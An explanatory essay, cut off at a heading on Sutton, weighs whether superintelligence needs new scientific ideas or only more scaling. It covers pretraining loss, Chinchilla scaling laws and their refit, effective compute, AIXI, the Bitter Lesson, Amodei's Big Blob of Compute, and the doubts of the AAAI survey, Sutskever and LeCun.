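# Does superintelligence need new scientific insight, or only more scaling? The genome-size and evolution arguments

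## What "only scaling" and "new insight" mean

Superintelligence usually means an AI that would outperform large groups of human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one yet. Some researchers think today's methods will get there with more computing power and data. Others think at least one scientific idea is still missing, and that no amount of scaling will make up for it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what the words mean, since some people count as "scaling" what others would call a new idea.

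Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower milestone than superintelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AGI at roughly the level of the median human and superintelligence far above it. By its definition, a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. Because the two milestones are so far apart, a method could be enough to reach AGI but not superintelligence.

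### How developers build current systems

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula, arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights, also called parameters, start out as random numbers. Training compares the network's output with the desired output, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and moves all the weights slightly in the better direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network that, without programmers writing rules for either step, comes to detect edges and basic shapes in its first layers and combine these into faces or objects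 in its deeper layers.

The first and best-known stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how predictions are scored with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The pretraining loss is the average of these scores over all the tokens in a text, so a lower loss means better prediction.

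A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to make it useful. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces a whole answer or a series of actions, a scoring procedure rates the result, and training shifts the weights so that highly rated outputs become more likely. The rating can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later stages let the model access it. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages have started to match and overtake general pretraining in the amount of computation they use.

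Models also use computation to answer questions. A "reasoning model" uses more of it because it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving its answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and invented a justification. A reasoning model considered pencils, candles and coffee beans, and chose the coffee bean.

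Scaling, in the strict sense, means raising the training compute, the data or the number of weights while leaving the training method otherwise unchanged. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train a model, and it is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that the company's frontier models mostly took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,000 years for that, so developers spread the work over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

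### Bits, bytes and description length

Some older arguments about intelligence concern how much information its design contains, measured in bits or bytes. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A byte is eight bits, enough to pick out one of 256 characters.

One string of a million characters repeats "AB" half a million times. Another records a million coin tosses, with A for heads and B for tails. Each takes up a million bytes in a plain text file. But in a common programming language, a program of about twenty characters, or 160 bits, can print the first string by repeating "AB" 500,000 times. A program that prints the second almost certainly has to contain the tosses themselves, at one bit each, so it is about a million bits long.

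The description length of a thing, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Random strings can rarely be shortened by much, because there are too few short programs to produce them. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n coin tosses, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one sequence in 2ᵏ has a program that saves more than k bits. For example, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. The choice of programming language changes the description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages, which hardly matters for large objects.

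Finding a short program for something shows that it is simple, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is complex, because there is no general method for computing the shortest program.

The description length of ordinary text falls between those of the two strings. Description length is connected to pretraining because a model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving likely continuations short codes and unlikely ones long codes. A model that treats all 256 possible bytes as equally likely needs 8 bits for each byte of text. *Parameter Golf*, an account of an effort to build a good small language model, reports that the baseline model OpenAI supplied needed about 1.22 bits, so it could compress the same text to less than a sixth of the size. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats "predictor" and "compressor" as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*,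 and argues that most of the other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, likewise describes pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text.

### The learning algorithm and the weights

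When people ask whether "the AI" is simple or complex, they may mean either the learning algorithm or the trained system. The learning algorithm is the code that lays out the network, measures its errors and updates the weights. The trained system consists mostly of the weights that this code produces.

The learning algorithm is much smaller than the weights it produces. A minimal working version takes a few thousand lines of code, perhaps a few hundred thousand bytes. A company's real code is far longer, but much of it is there to keep thousands of chips busy at once. The largest models have a trillion weights or more. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two trillion bytes, several million times the size of the minimal code.

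Most of a trained model's complexity comes from the world its training data describe, and very little comes from the learning procedure. Anyone with the code, the data and the random starting numbers could in principle rerun the training and get the same weights. The description length of the weights is therefore no greater than that of the code, data and starting numbers combined, however large the weights file is.

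Genewein and colleagues insist on this distinction when they discuss AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure, not with a finished model. They also liken an AI's source code to DNA and its memory state to lifetime experience. The analogy is natural, but people disagree about how far it holds for the human genome.

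### Three possibilities instead of two

"Scaling or new ideas?" leaves out most of what AI researchers do all day. They clean the training data, adjust the architecture, change the order in which a model meets its material. None of this is scaling in the strict sense, and few would call it a scientific breakthrough. It is better to separate three possibilities:

- More of the same recipe: larger models, more data and more computation, with the method held fixed.
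- Steady refinement: many improvements to the method, which let a model reach the same ability with less compute or fill a known gap.
- A paradigm shift: a change to the basic way in which people build or train AI systems.

Refinement and scaling can both be measured in effective compute. The research organisation Epoch AI defines this as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods and data, relative to some reference point. If a developer uses ten times the compute and a method that is four times as efficient, effective compute grows fortyfold. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes efficiency gains in terms of money. If a $10 million model solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, a twofold gain in efficiency achieves the same result for $5 million. Amodei calls this "shifting the curve" and adds that companies spend the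 savings on smarter models.

It is harder to say where a paradigm shift begins. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term for dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures or optimisation procedures. They class longer memory and learning after deployment, which large research communities already work on, as "evolutions" of the current paradigm. Amodei sets the bar much lower. For him, a paradigm shifts when "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit", or when developers add a new kind of scaling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay of February 2026, counts a change as a paradigm shift when people try to do something different, rather than the same thing more efficiently. Whether three well-known advances count as paradigm shifts depends on which definition is used.

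**The transformer (2017).** Earlier language models mostly used LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time while carrying along a running summary. The transformer replaced the summary with attention, which lets each position in a text draw directly on earlier ones, and chips can process a whole passage in parallel during training. Almost all leading models still use the transformer. By the standard of Genewein and colleagues, a new architecture like this looks like a paradigm shift, though the training goal and the method of adjusting weights carried over. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* treats it as the one big idea in the field's recent history, with rather modest gains in the core learning algorithm since. Epoch AI lists it as software progress, one efficiency gain among others. But the gain grew with scale. In small experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer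 was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The gain therefore does not divide neatly into a part due to the idea and a part due to scaling.

**Compute-optimal training (2022).** Training compute grows with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so the same compute can train a model a quarter of the size on four times as much text. Until 2022, the accepted rule for balancing the two made models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Researchers at Google DeepMind worked out a better balance, and their model Chinchilla outperformed larger ones. It is not obvious whether this was an insight, and sources describe it differently. Genewein and colleagues treat it as part of doing scaling properly. Epoch AI counts it as one of two changes behind most of the efficiency gained between LSTMs and modern transformers. *The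 nature of LLM algorithmic progress* describes it as the correction of a tuning mistake that took years to surface, partly because finding it required a series of very large and expensive training runs. All three descriptions seem fair, because the change added no new mechanism, had a large effect, and took scale to notice.

**Reasoning models (from 2024).** The sources disagree most about how to label these models. Amodei counts the use of reinforcement learning to train chains of thought as a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues put reinforcement learning and chains of thought inside the current paradigm. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) uses both labels within a few lines, saying that reasoning models reveal "a new scaling law" and that they belong to "an additional paradigm". Epoch AI again calls them software progress, while *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* places them among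 the changes that efficiency does not really measure. It is also unclear exactly what the event includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at answer time and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

Much of the dispute about superintelligence therefore depends on whether people count the middle category as scaling or as new insight. Suppose a forecaster expects superintelligence to come from larger training runs, a steady supply of small improvements and, every few years, a new training stage comparable to reasoning. A believer in scaling and someone who thinks new ideas are indispensable could both accept this forecast and disagree only about what to call it. The first would point out that nearly everything in it raises effective compute, and the second that progress would slow or stop without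 the improvements and the new stages.

Few people defend the strict version of "only scaling". Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe, left unchanged, will not reach even AGI. The substantive disagreement is over whether refining that recipe can lead to superintelligence or whether something outside the current paradigm must be found first. Effective compute cannot settle this by itself, because it assumes that the older method would have reached the same ability with enough computation. That assumption is false for some changes. For example, no amount of extra text teaches a text-only model to accept a photograph as input.

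Three older arguments do not rely on evidence from recent AI. The genome-size argument is that the human genome is too small to contain a very complex design for intelligence, so the core of that design must be fairly simple. The evolution argument is that evolution produced intelligence without any understanding, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The search-space objection is that there are so many possible algorithms that a search without insight would almost never find the right one.

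## The case that scaling existing methods is enough

The case for scaling, by contrast, starts from measurements of recent AI systems. Its supporters differ over details, but their argument usually needs four premises:

1. A language model's loss falls predictably as developers add compute, weights and data.
2. A model with a lower loss has broader abilities.
3. Developers can keep adding compute and data for long enough.
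4. Nothing stops the improvement at the human level.

If all four claims hold, AI will reach and surpass human ability without a new scientific idea. The evidence is strongest for the claim about loss. The argument depends most on the step from loss to ability, which is much harder to test.

### How loss falls with scale

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss follows power laws. When a developer doubles the number of weights, the part of the loss that depends on model size shrinks by the same percentage each time. Doubling the length of training has the same kind of effect on the part that depends on training length. The paper also advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large but the training text only 1.8 times as long. Developers followed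 the trend towards larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each learned from only about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected this advice. This is the work that produced Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

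L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best balance between the two for a fixed compute budget, which is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Because α and β are close, weights and text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

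Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer partly because of how they adjusted the weights. Developers normally make the adjustments smaller towards the end of training, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, however long it trained, so measurements from the middle of a run made short training look less effective than it was. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this contributed to the preference for large models.

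Chinchilla's formula also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β had increased the error. The new constants imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens per weight, compared with about 70 under the old ones. Chinchilla itself used about 20, and the other two methods in the original paper recommended the same ratio.

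Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Ten times its compute would pay for about 221 billion weights and 4.4 trillion tokens. Both sets of constants give a similar picture of the gain:

| Constants | Compute | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Chinchilla's | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published | Ten times as much | 1.690 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
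| Refitted | Chinchilla's | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Refitted | Ten times as much | 1.817 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

So ten times the compute lowers the total loss by only 3 or 4%. With the published constants, the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 15.5%. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks by roughly a third, and halving it takes between 50 and 100 times the compute, depending on the constants. Because the exponents are small, each further reduction of the same proportion takes many times more compute than the one before.

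Better methods could raise the exponents, as Hoffmann and colleagues encouraged future researchers to do. If both were 0.5, halving the removable loss would take only 16 times the compute. A supporter of scaling can reply that the existing exponents are good enough as long as compute keeps growing quickly, and that a slow, predictable fall in loss is easier to plan around than a breakthrough.

The formula's general shape carries over surprisingly well to models other than those used to fit it, but its exact predictions are less reliable. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted it to results from another collection of web text, with the two exponents set equal, and got 0.35 for both. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that it also describes models that refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing one token after another, although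 these need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule prescribes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the smaller runs in Hoffmann's data and used it to predict the larger ones, which went up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in compute widened. A forecaster can reasonably expect loss to keep falling, but should not rely on the second decimal place of a forecast for a model a thousand times larger.

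### Why lower loss might bring broader ability

The best-known argument that a drop of a few hundredths in loss matters comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay prompted by GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and used much the same design. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had built in a mechanism for doing so.

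Branwen describes how the average number of bits a model needs to encode each character of text falls during training. Random guessing takes 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Further improvements are tiny, but they require the model to learn much harder things. If a sentence says that Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, any reader would notice a "he" in place of "she", yet getting every pronoun right would save less than 0.02 bits per character on average. Remembering ten sentences later that a character is dead saves far less. According to Branwen, people manage about 0.7 bits per character, and the gap between that and a model's score must include whatever reasoning and common sense the model lacks.

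The essay also suggests why a large model would learn the reasoning instead of memorising more text. Memorising a few thousand sums takes less room in a network than a general method for addition, so a small model with little data will memorise. The internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so with enough data and training, the general method becomes the more compact way to predict them.

This leads to what Branwen calls the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can train ever larger versions of it and more sophisticated behaviour will appear. Branwen attributes a weak version to DeepMind at the time. On that version, researchers still have to find the right algorithms for each part of a mind, although every part will benefit from scale once they have found them.

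Chinchilla gives some support to the idea that small differences in loss matter. It used the same compute as Gopher but divided it better between model size and training data. By the formula above, this lowered the loss by only 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the constants. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. The two models also differed in a few smaller ways, which may explain part of the gain.

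The main objection is that nobody has a formula for predicting a model's abilities from its loss. Branwen asks what future models would learn if the loss kept falling, and admits, "I don't know." The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* accepts for the sake of argument that loss will keep falling, but doubts that this will make models any smarter. It predicts that larger models will produce text that sounds more like abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it."

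That prediction has failed. Genewein and colleagues report that by late 2026 AI systems had constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow, written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. But these systems also used reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, which GPT-3 lacked. Their success is strong evidence against the sceptic's forecast, but weaker evidence that lowering pretraining loss would have been enough without these additions.

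Abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and is scored as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in 12% of attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time will succeed in 82%. Genewein and colleagues mention research suggesting that at least some apparent jumps in ability come from scoring of this kind. This only partly answers the objection, because a forecaster still needs to know which steps a future model will get right.

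### The Bitter Lesson and the Big Blob of Compute

Because language models are recent, supporters of scaling also appeal to the longer history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and finds a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes the program.

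In chess, many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, through search and programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built around knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs designed to look for edges and simple shapes. According to Sutton, search and learning are the two methods that can use almost any amount of computation.

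The examples behind Sutton's lesson are a reason to prefer ideas that benefit from more compute, but they don't show whether the field already has all the ideas it needs. Nor do they show that ideas don't matter, as the lesson is sometimes taken to mean, since somebody had to invent the statistical methods and learning by self-play. Sutton also wants systems that can "discover like we can" and warns against filling them with what people have already discovered. A model trained to predict human writing benefits from more compute, but it fits this second part of the lesson less well because it learns from what people have already discovered.

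Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a 2024 conversation, goes further and argues that the ideas themselves depend on compute. He once thought that algorithms were what mattered and that waiting for faster computers was "magical thinking." He changed his mind partly because of GPT-3's success and partly because of how researchers actually make discoveries. They try many variations, most of which fail, and work out afterwards why one succeeded. With too little compute, they give up on a good idea before finding the version that works. His example is the residual network, which makes very deep networks trainable. Someone published the idea in 1988, but it worked only at a scale too small to be useful, and the field forgot it until 2015. If he is right, more compute produces more insight, so the two explanations in this debate, scaling and new insight, partly overlap.

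Amodei's version is the most explicit about what has to scale. He wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017 and restated it in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. It says that clever techniques matter very little compared with seven things:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
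- the length of training
- an objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale
- normalisation and conditioning, which Amodei counts as two items and which keep the numbers inside the network stable enough for training to work

Predicting text is one such objective, and earning rewards through reinforcement learning is another. Amodei said that reinforcement learning was now scaling in the same way. Each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points to a model's score on mathematics contests, and he reported the same pattern at Anthropic across a wide variety of tasks. Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, had no publicly known scaling law, which left outsiders with less evidence to check.

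Patel also raised an objection with Amodei that he associated with Sutton. A system with the core of human learning would not need specially built exercises to learn how to use a spreadsheet or a web browser, so perhaps the industry is scaling the wrong thing. Amodei answered with the early history of language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and could do tasks it had not been trained for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it could continue the pattern, in effect carrying out a rough linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way once the range of exercises is wide enough.

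He conceded that it is "a genuine puzzle" why models need trillions of tokens and people do not, but guessed that it doesn't matter, partly because he places pretraining somewhere between human learning and human evolution. He gave a 90% chance that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. His remaining doubt was partly about wars and other disruptions, and partly about work that is hard to check automatically, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

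The seven items make the hypothesis hard to refute, because advances that are arguably new ideas, such as a better objective or a better way to choose data, count as ingredients of scaling. If all seven kept improving and abilities stopped rising anyway, that would be strong evidence against it. In February 2026 Amodei said that pretraining was still bringing gains, and loss curves published that year also suggest this.

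### How long scale can keep growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly trends: chips give about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make each operation about three times as useful. This gives 11.25, which they round down. If this growth lasted until the end of the decade, effective compute would be about a thousand times what it is today.

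One of those three trends is algorithmic progress, so even this forecast doesn't describe scaling in the strict sense. Without algorithmic progress, the growth is a little under fourfold a year. Spending can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely, since ten more years would multiply the annual bill more than 9,000 times. Supporters of scaling need the trends to hold only until AI is capable enough to pay for further growth or to speed up research, but nobody knows when that will be. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the central question about this route may be whether scaling can last long enough, more than whether it would work.

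Data may run short sooner than money. By one projection in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, a balanced model with a trillion weights needs 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion weights needs 292 trillion. The supply of human-written text grows far more slowly than that. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. Developers are also using more text per weight than the balanced amount. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

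The usual reply is that compute can produce more data. A model can spend extra computation on a problem, keep only the better answers and learn from those. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in roughly this way. It searched for better moves than its network would have picked alone, trained the network to pick them directly, and then searched again with the improved network. Without selecting better answers, repeatedly training a model on its own output can make it worse. Developers can also produce data by letting models act in simulated environments and learn from the results.

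This reply is convincing where a computer can check answers, as in games, mathematics and much of programming. It is less convincing for history or political judgement, where there is no quick test. Also, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues describes the prediction of existing text, and its constants don't automatically apply to data that a model generates by trial and error. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the shortage could slow progress rather than fundamentally block it. That seems about right, although the evidence doesn't settle it.

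### AIXI as the theoretical limit

Genewein and colleagues offer a reason in principle to expect a predictor of text to become generally intelligent. Their argument is based on AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, who is one of the group. They measure intelligence by an agent's average reward over every task a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more, and no agent can score higher than AIXI on this measure.

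AIXI starts with no information about its environment, so it considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards. Each additional bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts out about a thousand times as probable. As observations arrive, programs that predicted them well gain weight and the others lose it. AIXI then picks the action that would bring the most reward in the long run, averaged over all the programs according to their weights. It needs no separate rule for curiosity, because this calculation already favors an experiment whenever the information would bring enough reward later.

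Most of the difficulty is in prediction. Genewein and colleagues cite work suggesting that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. If so, training a very large network to predict a very broad range of data can count as a limited approximation of AIXI that improves with scale. AIXI also requires planning on top of prediction, which developers have begun to add through reinforcement learning and longer computation before answering. On this view, current methods are at least headed in the right direction.

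The caveats are substantial, and Genewein and colleagues state most of them and call their own arguments neither complete nor conclusive. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Some approximations improve with more compute, but the simple ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for each small gain. Modern AI has not developed mainly from AIXI theory. The original version of AIXI also treats the agent as separate from the world it studies, and average performance over all possible worlds may be a poor guide to usefulness in this one. Today's models still have trouble with learning after deployment, very long tasks and reliable planning.

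Branwen had the same worry in 2020. Several known algorithms solve AI in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe, and he wondered why pretraining should be any different. His answer was that GPT-3 worked. That is the right kind of answer, because the theory can show at most that there is no known barrier in principle, and only experiments can show how much compute the approximation needs.

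### Brute force and very many copies

Genewein and colleagues point out that simply giving a crude search more compute fails almost everywhere outside toy problems. A chess position offers roughly 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play must do about 35 times the work to look one move further ahead. Ten times the compute isn't enough for even one extra move. Good chess programs ignore most lines and estimate who is winning without playing the game out, and even Sutton's favourite example of brute force did this.

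Supporters of scaling can reply that training a neural network is far more directed than trying every possibility. Each weight update uses information about which direction reduces the error, and a trained model has learned a great deal from its data about which answers are worth considering. But the built-in assumptions that make a search efficient can also limit what it finds. Genewein and colleagues expect the returns from scaling any particular design to diminish eventually, so that further progress in individual models will in practice need new ideas as well as more compute.

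They make one large exception. If individual systems stop improving at about the human level while compute continues to grow, developers could run millions of copies, each working much faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that billions of such copies would not amount to superintelligence. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a shorter essay from November, therefore treats better coordination between AI agents as a separate route from larger models.

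Their bar for superintelligence is the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years. If there are 50,000 experts, that is 500,000 person-years. A million copies of an AI running at ten times human speed would put in the equivalent hours in less than three weeks.

But more hours of work don't always produce more results, because some problems can't be divided into a million parts and some require experiments that take months however fast the researchers think. A million identical copies may also share the same blind spots, whereas human organisations benefit from people who know different things. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models can gain by working together. The argument also starts from AGI, so it gives no reason to think that scaling alone can reach AGI.

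## The case that something essential is missing

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling can reach AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

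Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the 76% result as a verdict on large language models, but the survey question covered every current approach. The question also left "scaling up" undefined, so a researcher who expected steady refinement of today's methods to produce AGI could have answered "unlikely" because refinement is more than scaling. The 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, since respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body.

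Some respondents thought the missing piece was symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought these techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. AAAI prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Neural networks have since become far better at reasoning, although the programs that check their mathematical proofs are symbolic.

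Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and David Deutsch have each claimed that a particular ingredient is missing. Such claims are easier to test than the general doubt that a survey can measure.

### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to situations that differ from their training. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests yet had so little economic effect. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologises and brings back the first bug.

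Sutskever described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that companies also design reinforcement learning exercises with the published tests in mind, perhaps without meaning to. If so, a high score is weak evidence about how a model will do at anything else.

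On this view, more scaling gives a model more practice but does not make it a different kind of learner. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and thinks the field is now returning to research with much bigger computers. He expects a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

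Sutskever thinks the missing piece is a general principle of learning. He has ideas about what it is but would not discuss them in public. His argument is that people see and move extremely well, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years to build in much of that ability. It had no time to prepare anyone for mathematics or programming, yet people reliably learn both. He concludes that people may simply have better learning algorithms than AI models do. That doesn't quite follow, because programmers may be reusing abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as planning. He also said that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the principle harder to copy.

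Part of the answer could be a better value function, which estimates during a task how well things are going. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks emotions do something similar for people, and recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles but needed hours to choose his socks. But Sutskever doesn't consider the value function fundamental, because he thinks a system without one could learn the same things, though more slowly.

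Sutskever's view of how researchers find new ideas differs from Branwen's, who argued that good ideas fail until there is enough compute to make them work. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the image network that set off the deep learning boom, trained on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. Both can be true if a small experiment is enough to find an idea but not to convince everyone else. Sutskever has a stake in the question, since his company had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals.

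His claim would fail if a developer scaled up an existing training method a hundredfold and got a model as dependable on unfamiliar work as on the tests. It would also be in doubt if a model trained on one narrow kind of task became good at very different ones.

### LeCun on the physical world

LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks used in computer vision, left Meta to co-found AMI Labs. He thinks today's systems lack a world model, which predicts what the world will be like after an action. He explains that a machine could use such a model to plan (Brown University, 2026). For example, a robot carrying a full glass of water could predict that tilting the glass would spill the water, and choose a different movement. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun also lists lasting memory, reasoning, and the ability to plan towards an objective, possibly at several levels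 of detail, as requirements.

More text might not help much, because writers leave out what every reader already knows. The AAAI report makes this point about common sense, which it says an agent can get only by interacting with the world. According to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun objects more broadly that systems trained to predict sequences of discrete tokens do not understand the world. A language model can give every possible next token a probability, but nobody can list everything that might appear in the next second of a video.

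LeCun therefore wants to train systems on images, video, audio and scientific data. But AAAI's panel warns that an agent can't learn how to act by watching video or reading. It needs to try things and see the consequences. The panel doesn't think this strictly requires a physical body, and it sees no intrinsic obstacle to building agents with human-level ability.

LeCun is much surer of his position than Sutskever. In the interview with Gamble, he asked whether today's models would lead to human-level intelligence and answered, "Absolutely no." French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as calling language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor readings. He thinks this is why nobody has a domestic robot or a level-five self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere a person can without supervision. He has a financial interest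 in being right, as AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build the alternative.

His examples suggest a fair test. LeCun would be wrong if someone built a competent household robot mainly by scaling up a language model, and right if the robot depended on a new kind of world model. The result could also be mixed. Leading models already accept images, and developers could feed video and sensor readings to much the same transformer. If that worked, LeCun would have been right that text was not enough but wrong to call the whole approach a dead end.

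### Sutton on learning from experience

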